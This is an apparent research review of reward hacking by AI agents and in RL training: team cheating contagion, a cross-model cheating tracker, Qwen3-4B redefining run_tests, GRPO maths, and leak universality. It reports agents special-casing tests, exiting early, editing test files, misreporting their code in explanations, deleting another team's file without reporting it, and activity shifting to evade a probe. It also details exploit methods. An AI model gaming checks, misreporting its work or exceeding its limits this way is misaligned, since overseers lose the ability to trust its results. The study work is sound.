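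The model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of runs when working alone. Vaid then ran it in teams of four or 16 agents over three rounds. After each round, the harness wrote every agent's code to a shared file and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

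This comparison probably overstates the effect. Cheats got into the file because a teammate had cheated on that problem, and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than others. A team with no cheats in its file was more likely to be working on a problem that agents weren't inclined to cheat on. In later experiments, Vaid avoided this bias by planting the cheats.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
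|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but in the first row gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 44% of runs with no cheat in view, compared with 7% when working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the label would be "accepted" when the code passed the visible tests. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it. The sentence describes the grader without encouraging cheating or lifting the ban.

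An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that the system tolerates cheating, and also gives it an example of code that passes. Changing only the label helps to separate these two effects. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 96% of runs, but adding a note to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%. When an AI reviewer had read the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw the results still cheated. For many agents, the example alone seems to be enough to prompt cheating.

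Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate's chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Most of this influence disappeared when the context was removed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. A single planted cheat spread until 30% of agents were cheating, but when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

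The model's weights were the same throughout. So an agent's attempt rate when working alone can be far lower than its rate in a team, and testing it alone with more seeds wouldn't correct the error.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't respond to any of this. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. If its true cheating rate on these problems were 4%, the chance of seeing no cheating in 84 runs would be only about 3%.

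### Differences between models

The widest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines these sources with figures from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

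| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's rate is hard to predict from its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

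These scenarios cover much more than coding tests. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because its definition includes crossing a boundary on the way to a goal. The table therefore measures a broader tendency than special-casing tests or exiting early, and a model could do badly without ever tampering with a harness.

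Five repeats are enough to estimate an average over 25 scenarios but too few for a reliable estimate of any single one. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs of a particular scenario will get through five runs without cheating about a third of the time.

The ranking of the models also changes from one test to another. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheats in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied hacks from example code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied hacks and Claude Opus 5.5 always refused. The two studies tested different versions of the models, but it would still be rash to say that either family resists bad examples in general.

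Despite its low figure, Fable 5.2 seemed about as prone overall as Opus 5.5 to exploiting weak graders. The runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like false alarms when peralice first skimmed them, because Fable 5.2's explanations described honest solutions. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code in ways that mattered. The model also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task with a known flaw.

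### What "reproduces across prompts" can mean

Someone who reports that an exploit "reproduces across prompts" may mean that the code still passes the grader or that agents keep writing it. None of these experiments measured q separately under each prompt, so the evidence for the first meaning is indirect, though fairly strong. The harness receives the code and the tests but not the instructions. A function that counts its calls will therefore pass two contradictory checks whether the prompt allowed this or emphatically banned it. Making the test files read-only, by contrast, blocked edits to them without any change in the instructions.

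The second meaning holds only for particular combinations of model, task and context. GPT-5 cheated on nearly all the conflicting contest problems under one prompt and on almost none under another. Telling o3 "please don't cheat" worked in the chess game but not on the training script. gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate went from 7% to 96% with no change to the rules. A claim that agents keep attempting an exploit therefore needs to specify the model, the full prompt and what other work the agent could see.

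## Independent training runs that learn the same exploit

Reinforcement learning can make a model routinely use an exploit that it almost never tried before. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being one model before and after such training. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The increase was largest on coding tasks. Part of it may come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks and couldn't have completed an exploit there.

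This comparison doesn't show which exploits the training rewarded, or whether another run would have found the same ones. To find out, researchers can build a grader with a known flaw and train the same model on it several times with different seeds. The seed changes the order of the problems and the random choices in the model's output, so each run succeeds and fails on different attempts. If the runs keep learning the same exploit, it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

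### A test function the model can redefine

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. In each prompt, the model is told that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but it isn't shown that function or told that it could replace it. The model writes a single reply without running anything, so it isn't a full coding agent, but its code runs alongside the tests, as an agent's often does.

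In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. For the `median` problem, the grader would in effect run this program:

```python
def run_tests():                  # the grader's tests
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5

def median(values):               # the model's submission
    return 0

def run_tests():
    pass

run_tests()                       # the grader's call
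```

The last line calls the model's `run_tests`, which does nothing, so no error occurs and the grader records a pass. Passing earns 3 points and compiling earns 0.5, so a hack scores 3.5, the same as a correct solution. An honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests scores 0.5.

The researchers count a response as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. They count a run as having hacked once hacks outnumber correct solutions.

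Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to redefine the function in 0.09% of its responses. A first version of the experiment ran for 200 training steps, and each step adjusted the model's parameters after it answered a batch of problems. Within about 80 to 100 steps, hacking became the dominant behavior in all three runs without a countermeasure. On new problems, these trained models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of responses they both solved the problem and redefined the function, which brings attempts at the exploit to about 93%. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

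The prompts for these new problems gave the test function other names, such as `verify_answer`. The models had learned to redefine whichever function the prompt named, rather than just memorising the name `run_tests`.

Some replacement functions returned immediately. Others printed results without checking them, checked only the examples from the problem statement, or compared the model's wrong output with equally wrong expected values. Training favoured replacements that couldn't fail, presumably because a proper check gives the model no reward when its code is wrong.

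It isn't clear that the model represented any of this as cheating. Wong and colleagues sampled hacks from around the time hacking took over in the unmonitored runs. Of these, 37% included a remark about the test function, for example calling it optional or a placeholder, and 42% included a comment describing the code as broken, incomplete or inefficient. The model may have learned only that adding a stand-in test function tends to earn reward. The behavior is still reward hacking under the definition used here, which doesn't depend on intent.

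To check for misunderstanding, the researchers also tried two other prompts, with one run each. In one, they explained that `run_tests()` uses assertions and raises an error when a test fails. In the other, they stated outright that a function with that name in the response would overwrite the grader's. They also did one run on each of two other loopholes. In both, the starter code contained a test function with the first ten tests, and the model had to return that function with its solution.

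The model learned to hack within 200 steps in all four runs. In the run with the more detailed explanation of the tests, however, it hacked only about 21% of the time afterwards. Confusion may have contributed to the 79%, or the difference may be an accident of the seed, and one run isn't enough to tell which. The loopholes with visible tests are weaker evidence of learning because the untrained model already exploited them occasionally.

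### How soon a run finds the exploit

An attempt rate of 0.09% is low enough that a developer could easily miss it. In a hundred sampled responses, the chance of seeing even one attempt is about 9%. But each training step in this experiment used 256 responses, 16 for each of 16 problems. The formula for rerunning a task also gives the chance of at least one attempt in a step:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{256} \approx 0.21.$$

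Over 20 steps, or 5,120 responses, the chance is 99%.

This calculation assumes that the responses are independent and that the model doesn't change over those steps, and neither is quite true. Attempts may cluster on a few problems, in which case the first attempt won't occur until one of those problems comes up, and training on honest solutions may raise or lower p in the meantime. Some attempts also fail. If only one in five earned the reward, a run would need about 100 steps instead of 20 for a 99% chance of a first success.

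Even so, the estimate makes it unsurprising that the exploit appeared in all three runs. It probably first appeared well before step 80 and then became more common over much of the remaining time.

### Why one success counts for so much

The runs used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares responses to the same problem. It gives each response an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

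where r_i is the response's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that in a group of 16, one response hacks and scores 3.5, and the other 15 are wrong and score 0.5. The mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is about 0.726. The hack's advantage is (3.5 − 0.6875) / 0.726, or about 3.9, and each wrong response gets about −0.26. The push towards the hack is 15 times as strong as the push away from any one of the wrong responses.

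The advantage depends on how many responses in the group get the high score, not on how high that score is. If the hack had scored 100, its advantage would still be 3.9, because the standard deviation would have grown in proportion. If k of the 16 responses get the high score, each of them has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k), and each of the others has −√(k/(16 − k)).

| Responses with the high score | Advantage of each | Advantage of each of the others |
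|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 of 16 | 0 | none |

The bottom row helps explain why a learned exploit tends to persist. Once every response in a group hacks, they all get the same score, so the rewards no longer change the model. A single honest response that failed in such a group would get an advantage of −3.87.

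Correct solutions also count towards k, because this grader scores them the same as hacks. If three responses solve the problem and one hacks, all four get an advantage of only 1.73. A hack's advantage is therefore largest on problems the model can't solve.

If this explanation is right, easier problems should slow hacking down, and Wong and colleagues found that they did. On their standard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, every run without a countermeasure hacked. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, only 60% of the runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking as well as delaying it.

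### Repeating the runs

These later results come from ten seeds per setting and 400 steps of training, which makes them much better evidence than the original three runs. Still, ten hacked runs out of ten don't prove that every run would hack, because a true rate of 80% would produce the same result about 11% of the time. The runs are also independent only from the start of this training, since they all begin with the same Qwen3-4B and its slight tendency to write a `run_tests` function.

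In *SimHack*, a separate group (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They report 325 training runs with Qwen3-4B and the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and 305 of these runs have the same redefinable function. They record the onset of hacking, which is the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. Their definition of a hack is broader because it includes some failed attempts and some correct solutions that come with a weakened test function.

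The onset of hacking varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their seed. Deng and colleagues took ten Qwen3-4B runs for each of eight training set-ups and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for one set-up. A developer who sees hacking begin at step 100 in one run therefore can't safely assume that the next run will be free of it until then.

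The initial hacking rate didn't determine the onset either, since some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the halfway mark. The discovery calculation suggests that more responses per problem could bring the onset forward. At the 0.09% rate, using 64 responses for each of 16 problems raises the chance of at least one attempt per step from 21% to 60%.

Starting with easy problems, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates hard problems late in training, and that correct solutions to them are too rare to compete with hacks.

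They also built a simulator of how hacking spreads during training. After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, they predicted the median onsets for the 4B model with an average error of 11%, half that of the five real runs. This suggests that hacking spreads in much the same way at both sizes, but the two models share a family and a grader, so the result doesn't show that the simulator would work for others.

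One of the eight set-ups may have avoided the problem almost entirely. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was less than half the usual value. Predictions from the simulator and from the five real runs both matched the median onset exactly. But Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset if hacking never reaches half of the responses, so the exact match probably means that few or none of these runs exploited the flawed grader that often before training ended.

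The other 20 runs used a different loophole. The prompt asked for "the most minimalist" code, and the grader accepted anything that passed the examples printed in the problem. Many responses that passed only the examples were incorrect solutions, and plain hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. One response to a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three particular grid sizes, and 0 for everything else. Asking for minimal code almost encourages this. Still, predicting a model's final shortcut from its most common one before training would have given the wrong answer.

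### Two exploits and a hint

It isn't very surprising that different runs exploit the same loophole when only one is available. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) left two open and trained a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on the 103 impossible contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. A submission could pass by calling `sys.exit(0)` before the first check or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The prompt described both exploits, with an example of each.

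Training lasted 24 steps. The researchers did five runs per condition with the original model and four per condition with a version they had first trained on invented documents presenting reward hacking as helpful. Some runs never learned to hack, but those that did reached a hacking rate of nearly 100% by the end. The version trained on the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably, with nearly all its runs hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

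The advantage formula fits this all-or-nothing pattern. Since honest solutions always fail here, a group without a successful hack contains no passing response for training to reinforce. A run that produces few hacks early on may reach step 24 before hacking becomes common, and a longer run might have ended differently. Jose and Stastny point out that a group in which every response hacks also produces almost no further change.

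They report a single hacking rate for both exploits, so their results can't show whether different runs learned the same one. Hu and colleagues took hacked code from two trained models, one of which mostly used `conftest.py` hooks while the other mostly exited early. This suggests that the exploit can vary between runs, though the two models may have differed in more than their seeds.

Runs that hack equally often can also differ in other ways. Jose and Stastny's study mainly tested whether the invented documents could keep a model that learns to hack from misbehaving elsewhere, and the documents did not. On the study's combined measure of such misbehaviour, scored from 0 to 1, the original model's hacking runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

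The hints make the Llama runs weaker evidence than the Qwen runs about what a model would discover for itself. They may also affect what it learns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed built on number puzzles, two Qwen models hacked at rates near 100% when the training prompt included instructions for overriding the checking function, and almost stopped once that hint was removed. Qwen3-4B had no such hint and kept hacking when the function's name changed, although its prompts still included the fact that a test function existed. None of these studies trained a model as large as Llama-3.3-70B repeatedly without a hint, so the evidence that models discover exploits on their own across seeds comes from small models.

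### Wider variation with a countermeasure

Without a countermeasure, all ten of the later runs on the standard problems hacked. When researchers try to stop the hacking, their success can depend on the seed.

Wong and colleagues tried a filter that used the real tests to identify hacks perfectly and exclude them from the training signal. Hacking still occurred in four of ten runs. The filter removed only responses that failed the real tests. A response that solved the problem and also redefined the test function remained in training and earned the full reward, so training could continue to encourage the redefinition. The model then went on redefining the function on problems it couldn't solve.

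The same filter had looked successful in the first version of the experiment, where the trained models hacked only 0.9% of the time. But that version had three seeds, and if the true risk of a breakout was 40% per run, all three runs would avoid one about 22% of the time. The later runs were also twice as long, which gave hacking more time to develop.

Averages can hide this variation. The first version also included a penalty based on a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time. The penalty cancelled the 3 points for passing, so a hack earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. Its expected reward was

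$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that the detector leaves alone. One of the three runs took up hacking, and the average rate afterwards was 15%. Most runs with a countermeasure in that version ended either with almost no hacking or with a rate of 40% to 60%, so the 15% probably combines one run at around 45% with two near zero. It doesn't describe any of the three.

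A detector built from a few runs may not transfer cleanly to others, even when the exploit is the same. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on hacks from three seeds and then penalised the responses it flagged. When they repeated those runs with the penalty, no hacking emerged, and the model's internal activity didn't shift in ways that evaded the probe. On seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but the internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

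## Why training favours exploits that work on many tasks

In most of these training experiments, a single exploit worked on every problem. Qwen3-4B's exploit, for example, was to redefine `run_tests`. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why training may spread such an exploit but suppress a wrong answer that works on only one task.

The theory needs two definitions. Call a wrong answer that the grader accepts a leak. Leak universality, u, is the share of tasks on which the grader accepts the same leak. With 64 tasks, u is 1 if the leak works on all of them and 1/64 if it works on one. The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over tasks:

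$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \frac{\pi(H_x \mid x)}{\pi(A_x \mid x)},$$

where N is the number of tasks, A_x is the set of answers the grader accepts on task x, H_x is the set of wrong answers among them, and π gives the model's probability of producing an answer in each set. Suppose a model answers a task correctly 40% of the time, gives an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and fails the other 50%. Its hack fraction on that task is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%.

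### If training only reweights accepted answers

The theory starts with an idealised form of training, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. On one task, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where r(y) is 1 if the grader accepts answer y and 0 if it doesn't, π₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. All accepted answers have the same r, so they must also have the same ratio π(y)/π₀(y). In other words, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The full solution is

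$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If β is about 0.455, e^(1/β) is about 9, and the probabilities in the example go from 40%, 10% and 50% to 72%, 18% and 10%. Correct answers are still four times as likely as hacks, so the hack fraction is still 20%, and in this sense the trained model only inherits its hacking from the base model.

Even here, the share of all answers that are hacks has risen from 10% to 18%, so a developer who only counted hacked runs might conclude that training had taught the model to cheat. Pooling the accepted answers from all tasks can also mislead, because this kind of training raises the pass rate most on hard tasks, where hacks often make up more of the accepted answers. In the experiment below, that effect alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057, so Li and colleagues calculate the fraction for each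 task first.

### How other tasks change the odds

Real training takes many small steps, often with little or no penalty, and all tasks use the same model parameters. A step that makes an answer more likely on one task can therefore make it more likely on others.

In a simple version of this training, each answer gets a push proportional to r − V, where V is the pass rate, the probability that the grader accepts an answer. (This is the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation.) Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer with probability p on every task, V is the same everywhere, and every task influences every other with strength κ. A task that accepts the answer contributes 1 − V, and a task that rejects it contributes −V. The average push on the answer's log-probability is then

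$$\kappa p\,[\,u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V\,] = \kappa p\,(u - V).$$

To leading order, training makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the correct one if u is greater than V, and less likely if u is smaller.

With 64 tasks and a pass rate of 0.44, each task contributes 1 − 0.44 if the grader accepts the leak on all 64, so the average is +0.56. If the grader accepts it on only one, that task contributes +0.56 and the other 63 contribute −0.44 each, for an average of −0.42. The model keeps giving the leaked answer on tasks where it fails, and the resulting updates make the model less likely to give it even on the one task where it works.

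The pass rate normally rises during training, so the push on an exploit can change direction. If a leak works on 60% of tasks, training makes the agent use it more when the pass rate is 0.44 and less once the pass rate exceeds 0.6. If a leak works on every task, the push shrinks as the pass rate approaches 1 but never turns negative. The push is also proportional to p, so use of a rare exploit should grow slowly at first.

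The formula doesn't include the number of wrong answers the grader accepts on each task, so two graders with the same error rate can push a model in opposite directions.

The assumption that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every task is unrealistic. Without it, u becomes a weighted share, with each task's weight depending on how often the model gives the answer there and how strongly that task influences the others. If the model gives the answer almost only on tasks that accept it, the weighted share is close to 1 even if there are few such tasks.

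Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, take a different approach and treat all hacks as one group. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer and ask when q, the share of accepted answers that are hacks, will grow. Their condition is

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0,$$

where s_H, s_G and s_R are the directions in which changing the parameters most increases the log-probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can encourage more hacking. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative enough to stop the growth.

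The reward can keep rising while the model gets worse at the task. If the pass rate goes from 50% to 80% while the share of passing answers that use an exploit goes from 10% to 50%, correct answers fall from 45% of all answers to 40%.

### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested their theory on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Their model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that always answered with two digits. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of each one exactly instead of sampling.

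For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the right product and one designated wrong number, which was not the right answer to any of the problems. At one extreme all the problems shared the same wrong number, and at the other each had its own. The grader accepted one wrong answer per problem in both cases, so only u changed.

The researchers first trained a base model that was good at some problems and poor at others. They included a small share of the accepted wrong numbers in its training target. The model's initial pass rate was 0.475, close to the 0.44 in the worked example. They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with ten seeds per condition.

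| | Hack fraction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.128 | 44.1% |
| After training, u = 1/64 | 0.025 | 97.4% |
| After training, u = 1 | 0.160 | 84.0% |

Training nearly eliminated the wrong numbers that worked on only one problem, but the wrong number shared across problems became slightly more common, on average, among accepted answers.

The researchers also replaced the transformer with a table that had separate parameters for each problem, so that training on one problem couldn't affect another. The table started with the same probabilities as the transformer. Its hack fraction rose by about 0.16 at both extremes of u, so hacking still increased without shared parameters, but the increase no longer depended on universality.

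A table differs from a transformer in other ways besides sharing, so another control gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. This is probably the better control, since only the sharing differs. Like the table, it largely removed the effect of universality. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong number, the separate copies lowered the hack fraction by 0.090 and answered correctly 95.9% of the time.

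The hack fraction moved from its original value in both controls, although the idealised baseline predicts that it would stay there. Even without sharing, ordinary gradient steps tend to favour whichever of two accepted answers is already more likely, and the choice of optimiser can change the fraction further.

### How far the results support the theory

At u = 1, the final hack fraction averaged 0.160, but the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and half of them finished below the base model's 0.128. Without the run at 0.56, the average would be about 0.11. At this learning rate, the experiment is therefore good evidence that training suppresses a narrow leak, but not good evidence that it amplifies a universal one.

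The result also depends on the learning rate. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from the base model under Adam, the optimiser used in the main experiment.

| Learning rate | Change at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 (main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| 0.03 (training diverged at u = 1) | +0.331 | +0.651 |

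In every row, the final rate of hacking was higher for the universal leak than for the narrow one. But training suppressed both at the lowest learning rate and amplified both at the two highest. The researchers had chosen a learning rate of 0.001 by a fixed rule, which was to take the smallest rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. At a learning rate of 0.003 the reward was practically the same, yet the hack fraction rose by 0.600 and all ten runs amplified the leak.

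Two other training methods produced clearer amplification. With GRPO, using eight sampled answers per problem, the hack fraction rose by 0.663 at u = 1 and fell by 0.103 at u = 1/64. Training switched from suppressing the hack to amplifying it at u = 0.27 with GRPO and at u = 0.07 with plain gradient steps. The simple formula would put this switch near the initial pass rate of 0.475 or higher, so it doesn't predict where training will start to favour a leak.

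This is partly because the base model gave each wrong number more often on the problems that accepted it. For a leak that worked on a quarter of the problems, those problems held 68% of the wrong number's total probability. With a base model that gave a wrong number almost equally often on every problem, sharing strengthened the suppression even for a leak that worked on half of them.

For individual problems, the direction of the push predicted by the simple formula matched the exact effect of other problems during training 53% of the time, little better than chance. The weighted version's prediction matched 70% of the time. Averaging over each condition and training step raised these figures to 71% and 93%. The weighted version seems to capture a real influence, but it leaves out other influences that are about as large.

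### Two patches of the same size

The most practical result concerns which grader flaws to fix first. Li and colleagues gave the grader two kinds of leak: one wrong number that it accepted on all 64 problems, and 64 other wrong numbers that it each accepted on only one problem. One patch removed the universal number and another removed the other 64, so each patch eliminated 64 cases in which the grader accepted a wrong answer to a problem. An audit that counted errors would rate the two patches equally.

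At the main experiment's learning rate, the model reached 98.7% accuracy after the universal patch and 90.9% after the other patch, a gap of about 8 points. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55.

The 38-point gap is the less typical result. The table without sharing had a gap of 6 points, so sharing may have contributed only about 2 points at the standard learning rate, and possibly none. At the higher rate, it seems to have contributed about 32.

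The model's score from the patched grader was at least 97.3% in every case, so a developer watching the reward would have had little warning. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that if the grader is the only source of feedback, the training record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, so no analysis of that record alone can distinguish the two cases.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model didn't solve the problem either. With the narrow leaks, training had been reducing the hack fraction. Raising β, the penalty's weight, to 0.3 eliminated that reduction, as the baseline predicts, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

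### What this suggests about coding exploits

Nobody has measured u for these exploits in a real training set, so applying the theory to coding agents requires some inference. If every task uses a harness that reads only the exit code, a call that ends the test process early should have a u near 1, and no task would discourage the exploit. If 30% of the tasks used a stricter harness, u would be 0.7, and the simple formula would predict that training favours the exploit until the pass rate reaches 70% and discourages it after that. An agent that learned to recognise the stricter harness could avoid this later discouragement by using the exploit only where it worked.

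The lookup table for `median` works on one task, so its u is tiny. But an agent would hardly ever submit that table for a task about converting dates, so training on other tasks would rarely discourage it. The theory therefore doesn't predict that the table would be suppressed as strongly as in the multiplication experiment, where the model sometimes gave the same wrong number on many problems.

Copying expected outputs from a test file works on any task where the agent can read the scoring tests, so training could plausibly strengthen this habit much as it would strengthen early exits.

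Some evidence suggests that training favours exploits that work on many tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a general rule from labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed each example's label instead, which was enough to pass the grader. Deng and colleagues' simulator estimates how much rewarding a hack on one problem raises hacking on others. The three problems with the largest estimated effect were unrelated, but the sample hacks from all three were shortcuts or stored answers. These estimates come from fitting the simulator to training records, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that removed the problems would be.

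An exploit can work on every task and still fail to spread. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, which gave the exploit a u of 1. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When the word was "python", they wrote code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

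The researchers then tried a range of three-token phrases. Phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they tended to become even rarer, apparently because the models learned to solve the sums before the phrases could become common. Easier problems also held back hacking in the Qwen3-4B runs, perhaps for the same reason.

Egashira and colleagues also found that a grader with fewer errors could lead to worse training results, so the number of errors is a poor guide to their effect. One version of the grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of wrong answers accepted but led to lower final accuracy, especially for one of the two models.

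### Inheritance or amplification

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly preserves the hacking already present in a base model or makes it much more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that it mostly preserves existing hacking. Zhang used 250 basic Python problems, each with about three original tests and about a hundred stricter ones. He trained the same small model on either the original or the stricter tests, with five seeds each, and repeated the experiment with two other model families.

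In the main model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed over 400 training steps, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Programs sampled from the base model before training also predicted which problems would produce the most of these wrong passes (rank correlation 0.80).

Zhang then sampled new programs from the untrained models to check for 11 recurring errors. Among programs that passed the original tests, nine of the 11 errors were at least as common before training as after it. Longer runs of 800 steps in two model families also showed no increase in the errors, although a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in one family.

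These were mostly ordinary wrong programs that passed weak tests, not deliberate exploits, and a search for signs of hacking found none. A detailed audit of the main model's 2,821 rewarded failures found a real error in 47.6% of them. The rest included correct programs that stricter but faulty tests had rejected.

*Countdown-Code* provides the main evidence for amplification. Its models solve number puzzles by editing a solution file, but they can also edit the test file. Changing the test to always return `True` works on every puzzle. When researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in about 1.2% of them.

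After this preparation, the models started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 96.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, though it had seen the same examples and could use the same exploit. The fact that an exploit works on many tasks therefore can't fully explain why training favours it.

The examples also seem to have affected which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without the examples, never replaced the test and instead changed the puzzle's target number. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning the 7B model, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The increase in hacking during reinforcement learning therefore depended on something the model had learned in fine-tuning.

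Li and colleagues hypothesise that universality might explain the disagreement. Each wrong program in Zhang's experiment passed the tests of a particular problem, while replacing the test file works on every puzzle. The hypothesis doesn't fit perfectly, because Zhang found that narrow leaks persisted, whereas the multiplication model nearly stopped using them. Perhaps Zhang's models rarely produced the same wrong program on other problems, so training had few chances to discourage it. The two studies used different models and kinds of exploit, which could also matter.

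The two accounts make different predictions for repeated training runs:

| | Inheritance | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The hack already makes up a similar share of accepted answers | The hack may be almost absent |
| During training | Its share of accepted answers stays about the same | Its share grows |
| Across seeds from one base model | Similar errors at similar rates | Often the same exploit, but with different onsets and sometimes different final rates |

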